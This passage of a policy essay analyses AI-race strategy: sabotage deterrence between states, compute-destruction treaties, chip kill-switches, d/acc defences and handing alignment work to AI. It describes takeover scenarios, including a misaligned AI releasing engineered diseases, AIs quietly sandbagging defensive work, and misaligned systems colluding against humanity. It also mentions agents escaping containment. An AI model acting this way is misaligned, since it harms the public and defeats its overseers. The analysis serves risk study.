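Some supporters of a national project would sabotage Chinese AI so that the United States can win, but sabotage could also keep anyone from winning. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI will provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

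A state that builds superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. The attacks would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and then attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

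Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way, whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, from the recommendation to make the standoff more stable. States could do this, for example, by telling rivals in advance which steps will bring which response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to ask whether the victim could identify the attacker, because wrecking a data centre delays the project either way. The RAND analyst Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to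 Superintelligence* that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first. This was MAD's most reassuring feature, and MAIM lacks it because MAIM works only if striking first helps.

To hold rivals back, a threat to destroy computing power needs a line that both sides can recognise, enough time to notice that a rival has crossed it, a strike that is believable and strong enough, and a way to keep small attacks from growing into a war. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), applied a similar checklist and concluded that the original form of MAIM was unlikely to be effective or stable.

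### A line that rivals can see

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human help and drives an intelligence explosion. This is the right thing to fear, but it has no obvious starting date. Abecassis expects AI systems to take over research gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. A model that programs better is usually also better at AI research, even if its developers wanted it for something else. Developers can also make a model more capable after training, so they may not know how close they are to the line. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. It would be hard to say which month of that process a rival should have treated as the line.

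Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the uncertainty still restrains it. These examples are only partly reassuring, because both sides would notice a blackout or an aircraft over the border the same day, while automation inside a company's offices is gradual and mostly out of sight. A government could therefore approach the line without realising how alarmed its rival had become.

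Hendrycks and Khoja would clarify where the line is through continual talks and, if necessary, small warning attacks. Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which foreign governments can monitor more easily. This would make the threat clearer but would forbid far more. The original proposal is meant to let AI keep improving under mutual supervision, while a ban on large data centres would be close to MIRI's treaty, except that countries would comply under threat of attack instead of by consent.

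### Noticing in time

Let *E* be the length of the intelligence explosion. The threat can work only if

detection time + decision time + strike time < *E*.

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put *E* at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Abecassis thinks the explosion could be too quick for anyone to identify it and respond. This disagreement is especially important here because a state that finished early could also use its new AI to block the strike. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

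*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two ways deterrence could go wrong. A government might miss signs of a real advance and let its rival dominate, or it might mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without cause. Attacking more readily lowers the risk of the first error but raises the risk of the second, and attacking less readily does the opposite, so only better information reduces both.

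Inspections would let states see their rivals' AI projects, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it has no means of seeing. It could instead threaten something visible, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin with espionage, which their intelligence services carry out anyway, and add inspections later. That plausibly avoids the circularity, provided the spies can gain access to rivals' projects.

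This gives supporters of MAIM an awkward reason to want imperfect security. Delaney's list of policies that would suit them includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 doing the opposite. An intermediate level of security might keep out terrorists while still letting a capable state spy, but that state could probably also copy the model. Theft would help MAIM by making the leader less threatening, but it would also give a second government a dangerous system.

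### A strong enough strike

AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Harris and Harris also found that a cheap attack could disable a $2 billion site for six months.

Stopping a whole country's AI work is much harder than closing one site. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's progress closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those within its reach. AI chips vary more than those centrifuges did and belong to many organisations, some of which could switch off the power when an attack began. In the war games Abecassis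 has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly and both carry on more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

A threat must also make stopping more attractive than going on. Suppose a government thinks its project has a chance *p* of succeeding despite sabotage, puts a value *V* on success, and expects the attacks to cost it *K* on top of the lost project. If stopping is worth zero, it will continue when

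*p* × *V* > *K*.

Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project the enemy destroys. If so, being attacked adds almost nothing to the loss, and even a small chance of success is a reason to continue. Attackers can lower that chance, but the evidence on sabotage suggests that they can't get it near zero. To deter the state, they would then have to add to its losses by hitting things other than AI. If success is worth 100 and has a 20% chance, the extra damage has to exceed 20. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to turn from a threat to block a project into a threat to punish a country, which is much more likely to start a war.

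An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that states will accept the risk of misalignment, even though it should make success less attractive, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner benefits. This follows if governments are sure that somebody will build the AI anyway. A government that could stop its rivals by stopping itself would have a reason to avoid the risk altogether.

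Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If rivals reserve their severest threats for an intelligence recursion, a developer may choose slower and safer methods. Protecting a project from attack also takes money and effort away from research. This defence is reasonable but much more modest than the original argument. A state that slows down may still reach superintelligence a year or two later.

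Delaney has estimated the odds that the prediction holds if the United States leads and China threatens it. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. He doesn't go above 70% on the first estimate partly because an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would still be a strong deterrent. Many influential people in China also doubt that present methods can lead to superintelligence.

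### Keeping small attacks small

Gradually harsher attacks are meant to give the other side chances to back down. They would also make the threat more credible, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and a first cyberattack would be harder to dismiss than another statement. But the target may retaliate at each step, and because AI data centres increasingly serve the wider economy and the armed forces, it might regard a limited attack as a much larger one.

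Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government with poor information might attack early even if no one had written a doctrine. They think Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. They are right that a race without MAIM would not be peaceful, but preparing for sabotage may not make it calmer, because a government with plans, targets and trained teams can act on a mistaken report much faster than one without them.

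Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, and disperse, hide and harden their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr's case relies on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers permanent dominance. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change this. His approach is less likely than MAIM to cause a war if AI develops gradually, but if it doesn't, hardened data centres would protect the project that most needed stopping. Neither promises nor hardening would stop a careless state from building a lethal AI.

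### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses a threat against data centres for another purpose. Its Plan A lets chips accumulate while holding back software, so a race that resumed after a breakdown would be much faster. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. By the Project's estimate of how compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, that twelvefold speedup would need about 35 times as many chips. Davidson, who assumes a hundredfold increase, estimates two weeks instead of a month.

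The proposed remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Sites far from towns would let an attacker destroy the machines with little loss of life. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country to keep working. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's.

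Each country keeps a stock of older chips in "cold storage", which its rival can't attack. After the destruction, this stock leaves each country with roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

| | MAIM | Compute destruction in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | No treaty required | Part of a verified treaty |
| Trigger | A rival nears superintelligence | A rival breaks the deal |
| Target | The rival's AI project | Computing power built since the deal |
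| Means of attack | Whatever each state can find | Access the treaty provides |
| Intended result | Nobody tries for dominance | Computing power returns to its old level |

MAIM aims to deter a government from building something, whereas compute destruction makes a failed slowdown less damaging by removing the hardware that accumulated during it. The treaty solves some of MAIM's problems by providing a written limit, inspectors and easy targets. But bombing the hardware would not quite restore the original starting position, because published algorithms, stolen models and any finished safety research would survive.

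### Would the remedy work?

Davidson accepts the basic logic of Plan A but sees three difficulties with the threat. The first is how little time there would be to respond. The inequality for MAIM applies here too, but with a much smaller *E*. If the explosion takes two weeks in 2033, inspectors and leaders have to act within days, and if it takes less than a day in 2040, they have hours. The cheating side might also use millions of expert AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. Davidson suggests making AI systems everywhere refuse such work, although the people who maintain the equipment need to study its weaknesses too.

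His second difficulty is that the strike could fail, because the cheating country could fly in troops to defend its data centres and might already have disabled the switches on its chips. Banning its forces from anywhere near the host country would help. The arrangement gets worse when a third power catches up. If Europe placed some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not destroy them all without China's help. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop them.

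Davidson worries most about whether anyone would order an attack on a rival's computing power. Under MAD, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. A country that caught its rival cheating would also have to fear retaliation, which protects the cheat. Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because the cheating country could quickly rebuild them with its chip factories and robots. Plan A therefore makes those vulnerable to attack as well. By the later years they would make up most of the physical economy, so each government would have to destroy most of the other's physical economy and expect to lose most of its own.

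Suppose Chinese leaders regard this loss as a third as bad as an out-of-control superintelligence. They should strike only if doing so lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 33 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strongly leaders would have to believe in the danger and keep believing in it through changes of government. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far stronger.

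One possible fix is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it. It would also require people to trust powerful AI with weapons during a slowdown meant to find out whether they can trust AI.

The "continue" messages address the problem of will better. Withholding a message destroys nothing, so a government could do it on weaker evidence and start sending again if the alarm proved false. The chips also stop by default if frightened officials can't agree on what to do. A government would need bombs only if its rival had defeated the switches, which would be strong evidence of cheating. This works only if the switches can withstand years of attempts to defeat them by the country that owns the chips. The rival would probably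 switch off the other side's chips in reply, so even a mistaken shutdown would interrupt both economies.

The remedy therefore works against the chip build-up only if detection happens within hours and at least one method of stopping the chips is reliable and not too drastic to use. Neither condition is assured today. Davidson calls the threat too fragile as it stands, which seems right for the bombing but somewhat too harsh for the switches.

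Destruction would also widen America's lead in computing power. Davidson reports that in 2040 under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but the chips in cold storage are split 80% to 8%. If both sides carried out the threat, China would go from about half of America's computing power to a tenth. China therefore has a lot to lose by cheating. An American president who wanted to race would lose a great deal of wealth but regain most of the old advantage in hardware. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much closer to winning than it is now, and it would have the same published algorithms as everyone else. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably leave the world under one dictator, though he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of that outcome.

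His alternative is to hold hardware constant and improve software first, which would leave fewer chips to destroy. To keep hidden projects from getting the new software, he suggests improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on any chips except those in the approved data centres. There would also be fewer new factories to bomb, so a government that caught its rival cheating would have less of its own to lose.

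## Can defensive technology remove the need to stop anyone?

Every plan examined so far depends on stopping everyone from building a dangerous AI, whether through self-restraint, a treaty or a threat. Defensive technology would make the world so hard to attack that people would survive even if somebody built one. Nobody would then have to find every hidden data centre or use force against a country that refused to sign the treaty. Paul Christiano hopes for a version of this, in which aligned systems use up the "free energy" an unaligned one needs.

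Suppose *n* actors each build a powerful AI, each AI has a chance *m* of turning on humanity, and an attack has a chance *s* of succeeding. If the attacks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m* × *s*)^*n*.

Treaties and pivotal acts reduce the number of builders (*n*), alignment research reduces the chance that each AI turns hostile (*m*), and defences reduce the chance that an attack succeeds (*s*). To take invented numbers, with five builders and an even chance that each AI turns hostile, the risk of at least one successful attack is 97% if every attack succeeds, 23% if one in ten does, and 2.5% if one in a hundred does. Imperfect defences can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but they have to work against every kind of attack, because a hostile AI would choose the one most likely to succeed.

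### From Bostrom to d/acc

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*. He argued that people may be unable to stop a technology for good, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. The world is safer if the ability to make vaccines within weeks arrives before the ability to design viruses cheaply.

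Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, turned this principle into a political programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it *d/acc*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wrote that too many plans to save the world rely on giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best.

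The programme is about the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much defenders must spend to offset what attackers spend. Buterin thinks this balance shapes politics as well as war. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade, whereas people on the open Eurasian steppe had no such protection. He wants technology to give everyone protection like Switzerland's.

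Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that dropping any part of the programme makes the outcome worse. In his view, without the emphasis on defence, the world constantly risks catastrophe or a permanent, self-appointed protector. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge of safety may itself be dangerous. Without acceleration, whoever cheats most on the slowdown gets ahead. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that this stance combines ideas people often think conflict, and is not simply a call to slow down or speed up.

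Buterin doesn't expect the market to make the right choices on its own. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed an agreement to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate support. For d/acc, he suggests public funding for open-source projects and legal liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. The liability rule would give every hospital, laboratory and cloud company a financial reason to secure its machines, without any official having to decide how.

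He divides defence into four fields.

| Field | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of necessities, missile defence |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Clean indoor air, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking | Isolated programs, secure chips, mathematical proofs about code |
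| Information | Deception and manipulation | Fact-checking by users, prediction markets, personal AI assistants |

The last two differ in whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief emptying somebody's account is in the wrong, but people often dispute whether a political post is misleading. Buterin therefore favours tools such as Community Notes, which corrects Twitter posts with notes that users from across the political spectrum have approved.

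Some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whereas tools that help people live without long supply chains are of little use to an aggressor.

### Software, where defence can win

Buterin expects cybersecurity to end up strongly favouring the defender. Once a developer repairs a flaw that lets intruders misuse a program, the same repair protects every copy with almost no extra work. Developers can also search for flaws before they release a program. Buterin expects them to run good flaw-finding AI on every new version once it is openly available, so attackers will see only programs that have already passed the search.

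He expects two kinds of flaw to survive, those caused by people failing to specify what they want a program to do and those in programs where security matters little. He thinks neither would let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive. This seems too optimistic about the first kind, since even perfect code will let in an intruder who has persuaded an employee to grant access.

Buterin's evidence for the trend is thin. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) shows a chart of falling error rates, which comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes that programmers use the best security techniques. His earlier essay has a better example. Anyone who could break into cryptocurrency owners' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet after more than a decade most of the money had not been stolen. However, those wallets had only faced human-level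 attackers.

Even if defenders win in the end, they have to survive until then. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, and that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. Defenders who get the best models first can use that gap, provided that

time to find flaws + time to repair them + time to install the repairs < head start.

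Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are early attempts to use the head start. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, want a larger, three-year national effort called Operation Patchlight. It would give AI security tools and free computing power to the defenders of critical infrastructure, and would repair widely used open-source code before attackers could exploit it. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare.

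The last term in the inequality is probably the hardest to shorten. An AI may find and repair a flaw in an afternoon, but a hospital that can't switch off its machines may take months to install the update. More thorough repairs take even longer. The Great Refactor, another of the proposals, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It aims to secure the most important code libraries before 2030, years after the new attackers arrive.

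Missing even a few flaws can matter. If a system has 100 serious flaws and defenders have a 99% chance of repairing each one in time, they have only a 37% chance of repairing them all. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 90%. This is why Buterin also wants programs isolated from each other, so that an intruder who gets into one still has to break into the next.

Anthropic repaired thousands of flaws in its own systems in 2026, which is encouraging, but nobody can tell from that count how many remain. OpenAI's agents still escaped environments meant to contain them.

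The head start also helps only if defenders have the best AI. Fist and colleagues give a rate at which hacking ability triples in eight months, so defenders with the newest model would have a threefold advantage over attackers whose model is eight months older. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the advanced model was on the attacking side.

Better defences could still reduce the need for a slowdown. Fist and colleagues argue that if the world's software had been secure at the start of 2026, the US government might not have restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable after its release. They also think greater resilience would raise the level of AI ability at which governments need to slow development. More capable models could therefore be released, but society would still be unable to withstand models above some level of ability.

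### Pathogens, where it may not

Biology lacks software's main advantage, which is that a repair can be copied. A new vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people. Fist and colleagues write that biological attacks take less time than defences, cost less, and gain more from AI. Attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can provide. Defenders lack manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure, which AI so far does much less to supply.

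Buterin noted in 2023 that anyone could design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and have it within five days. An attacker could also release a virus without being traced, so the threat of retaliation would not deter them much. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that misuse of AI by weak actors is mostly manageable, but he makes an exception for biological weapons.

It is disputed how much AI already helps a novice make such a weapon. Fist and colleagues report that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but that newer models have kept improving on every biology test, including tests of practical laboratory skill. They want to start building defences anyway, because doing so takes so long.

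Buterin's main proposal is to make any disease spread less easily. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, within his overall estimate of 10–20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

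A tenfold cut in transmission, the lower end of his range, would not stop a measles outbreak. In a population without immunity, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so after a tenfold cut each patient would still infect more than one other person. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, and the outbreak would die away. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the protection. If each measure reached only half of the places or people it should, and people mixed evenly, most of the effect would disappear.

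| Measure | Reduction if universal | Reduction at half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Prompt quarantine | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Stronger immunity | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | 2.9 times |

A 2.9-fold cut would barely contain the original strain of COVID-19, and somebody designing a weapon could aim for a disease that spreads much more easily. Biological defence therefore depends more on installing the right devices nearly everywhere than on inventing them. Buterin prefers passive measures such as air filters partly because they don't rely on people following instructions. In his sketch of a pandemic in 2042, only 60% of people need to follow basic advice, because filtered air has already prevented much of the spread.

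Most of this is still at an early stage. Balvi, a fund Buterin helped start, pays for research on far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light for disinfecting indoor air, and for air monitoring, open-source vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Fist and colleagues ask the US government to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. It would sequence all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so it could detect previously unknown viruses. They also ask for large trials of far-UVC and disinfecting vapours, then for incentives to install such equipment in buildings. Those trials haven't been done yet, so the hoped-for fourfold cut in transmission through cleaner air is still unproven.

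Their list also includes screening the customers and orders of companies that make DNA. This is probably one of the cheapest ways to prevent an attack, but much like controls on AI chips, it works by denying some people what they need. So even in biology, the practical programme includes stopping some people.

### Does it hold against a superintelligence?

A defence that stops human-level attackers might still fail against the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022. Buterin discussed this possibility in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 controls the world. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

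Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now. Yet it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that the victims would have advanced AI too, and that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

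The defences would not have to guarantee survival. Buterin thinks an AI that already has a powerful position in the world might be deterred from risking it if an attack had a high chance of partly failing. This is reasonable for an AI whose power has stopped growing, but one that expects to become stronger could wait, so deterrence might only postpone the attack.

By his own account, the argument depends on three conditions:

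1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 can't immediately hack everybody else's defences.
3. It doesn't control public information so completely that people no longer want to defend themselves.

For the third condition, he proposes that people have an AI assistant that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have advice from an assistant almost as intelligent as the persuader. He doubts that everyone would get one in time, but thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

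Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the scenario's worse ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He accepts that a friendly AI close behind the leader could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. But he expects companies to merge or drive each other out of business, and he fears that an AI six months behind would lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. Yet he expects that aligning an AI properly would set a company back by more than three months, so a company careful enough to build a friendly AI would probably be too far behind for that AI to defend against the leader's.

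Tom Davidson disagreed in the comments. He thought six months would matter little, because an AI takeover would need a lot of physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out. He also took Buterin's argument as a reason to keep several AI projects going instead of merging them, since the world could then benefit if even one solved alignment.

Who is right about the six months depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. In the worst case, a single discovery suddenly puts one AI far ahead. A six-month lead makes an AI 2.3 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every five months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Growth speeds up in an intelligence explosion, so d/acc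 works best if none occurs or if somebody prevents it.

Slow construction may not favour the defenders either. They would have to install filters and lamps in millions of buildings, whereas a virus can spread from a single laboratory. Construction delays would slow an AI that needed a robot army more than one that needed only a disease.

#### Unknown routes

The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought Buterin was wrong to go through the attacker's tools one at a time, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human can think of. Another reader suggested that the AI could get round air filters by designing a virus with an unusual property, then supplying the world with filters that stop every virus except that one.

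Some defences work against attacks nobody has imagined. Ultraviolet light damages germs whether or not anyone has identified them, and a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, including ones that no hacker has discovered. Buterin adds that if a hundred million superintelligent programmers could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much less powerful than its critics claim. But each such defence covers only one kind of attack. Buterin admits that his biological measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or *mirror life*, organisms made of mirror-image molecules that natural immune systems might not recognise. He does not expect either to give the AI a sudden, complete victory. His view is plausible for these two known dangers but is little guide to unknown ones.

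Demski's second objection seems more serious. The best defences would come from the best AI systems, and in the scenario those systems are all on the same side. They could fail to invent a device that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

Davidson thought developers might notice if their AIs held back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that an organisation can neglect good ideas without anyone concluding that it is evil. An AI could run many impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop it. After an exchange with Lukas Finnveden, he granted that the test might work if the whole company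 distrusted its AI, but he expected its leaders to trust the AI and worry about China instead. Davidson's comparison still takes little enough effort to be worth doing, though it would catch only sabotage that human experts can recognise.

Having several AI systems would not necessarily help. Finnveden pointed out that if they were all misaligned, they could overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Such an alliance would break the assumption of independent attacks in the calculation at the start of this section. Davidson thought one system might betray the others in return for a reward, and that humans could make their promises credible through courts and contracts. Finnveden supported offering such deals, but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

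Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less about whether a sudden extermination would succeed than about what would happen if it failed. Kokotajlo agrees that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike, and he suspects that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he thinks Consensus-1 would still win the war that followed, because an unhackable power grid would not be enough for France if it also had to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

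Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He noted that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defence. Software is a partial exception, because companies lose money when hackers break in. Companies have no comparable financial reason to provide clean air, although it may matter more for survival.

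### Who controls the defences?

Buterin wants most defences to protect potential victims directly ("armouring the sheep") and fewer to rely on finding attackers ("hunting the wolves"). A worldwide surveillance system might catch terrorists, but a powerful AI could take it over and use it against everyone. An air filter is much harder to turn into a weapon. Directly protective measures also alarm rival states less and require little agreement between them, so d/acc does well on the tests of provocation and consent.

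Kokotajlo would also rather protect potential victims than stop attackers, but doubts that people always have the choice. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar. He argues that the world may be able to tolerate weaker misaligned AI systems, but that the most powerful ones must be aligned. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI and wants international regulation to prevent one.

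A harder problem is that wide access to AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Buterin argues that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so AI has to spread to the people who might be attacked. He therefore thinks hostility to open models is becoming riskier, though he doesn't think making a model open is enough reason to speed up frontier AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this hostility is becoming riskier, but one of his readers pointed out that people already strip the safeguards from open models. Both a hospital's security team and a criminal who wants to attack the hospital can use such a model.

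In software, wide access to AI models could help defenders more in the long run, since every repair protects many users. In biology, it could help attackers more, because they need information while defenders need factories. But a single general-purpose model may be skilled in both fields. Fist and colleagues suggest restricting access to the small part of pathogen data most useful for misuse, which might keep some dangerous knowledge out of open models without making them worse at security. This would become less effective as models got better at working out the missing knowledge.

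Early-access programmes are a compromise that lets defenders use a model before it becomes widely available. But the company that runs the programme decides who counts as a defender. A national grid operator would presumably qualify, while a small open-source project or a foreign government might not. The longer the company withholds general access, the more safety depends on its judgement, and defensive acceleration is meant to avoid that kind of central control.

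### A switch for the world's chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years later. They said his defences would be excellent if the world had fifty years to build them. In response, *d/acc* adds a fallback in case liability rules prove too weak. Governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. This would buy time, and he thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

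In the more advanced version, every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week. Each signature would come from a different major international body, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so officials could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. Buterin considers this essential because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

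The switch would not affect laptops, and it would have little effect on developers until somebody used it. But it would take time to become effective, because chips already in use would lack the component. If the world's computing power tripled every year, those older chips would still provide about a ninth of it after two years, so officials could cut the total by slightly less than 90%. Any one of the three bodies could also stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That protects against reckless haste, but it gives three institutions a great deal of power, which conflicts with the programme's aim of dispersing power.

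Buterin calls both liability and the switch temporary stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The switch is meant to buy time to finish the defences. He also supports slowing superintelligence more generally, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in thirty. So he does not claim that defence removes the need to stop anyone, at least until the defences are finished.

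Using the switch would weaken some of those defences. AI systems that search for software flaws or scan wastewater for new viruses may run on the same industrial chips as the systems officials want to stop. A covert project with older chips would keep its computing power while the defenders lost most of theirs. So before anyone pressed the switch, the most important defences would need to work without much AI, as air filters and software that has already been fixed do.

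## Can the work be handed to AI systems step by step?

Most of the plans described so far buy time, which somebody must then use to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could manage this alone even in ten years, so he and many others expect AI systems to do most of the work. Developers would start by giving alignment research to systems weak enough for people to check. They would use the results to judge whether a slightly stronger system can be trusted, then repeat the process with that system. If this worked, nobody would have to get from today's AI to an aligned superintelligence in one step. At some point in the process, called the *handoff*, people would begin to rely on AI systems for safety research or decisions that they can no longer check themselves.

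The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that developers may have little choice but to hand safety work to AI. If an intelligence explosion begins while that work still depends on people, who are slow and few, it will fall behind unless somebody holds AI development back for a long time. Carlsmith doubts that anyone will, so he wants AI to speed up safety work too, a project he calls "AI for AI safety". He now works at Anthropic, though he says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

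### From one system to the next

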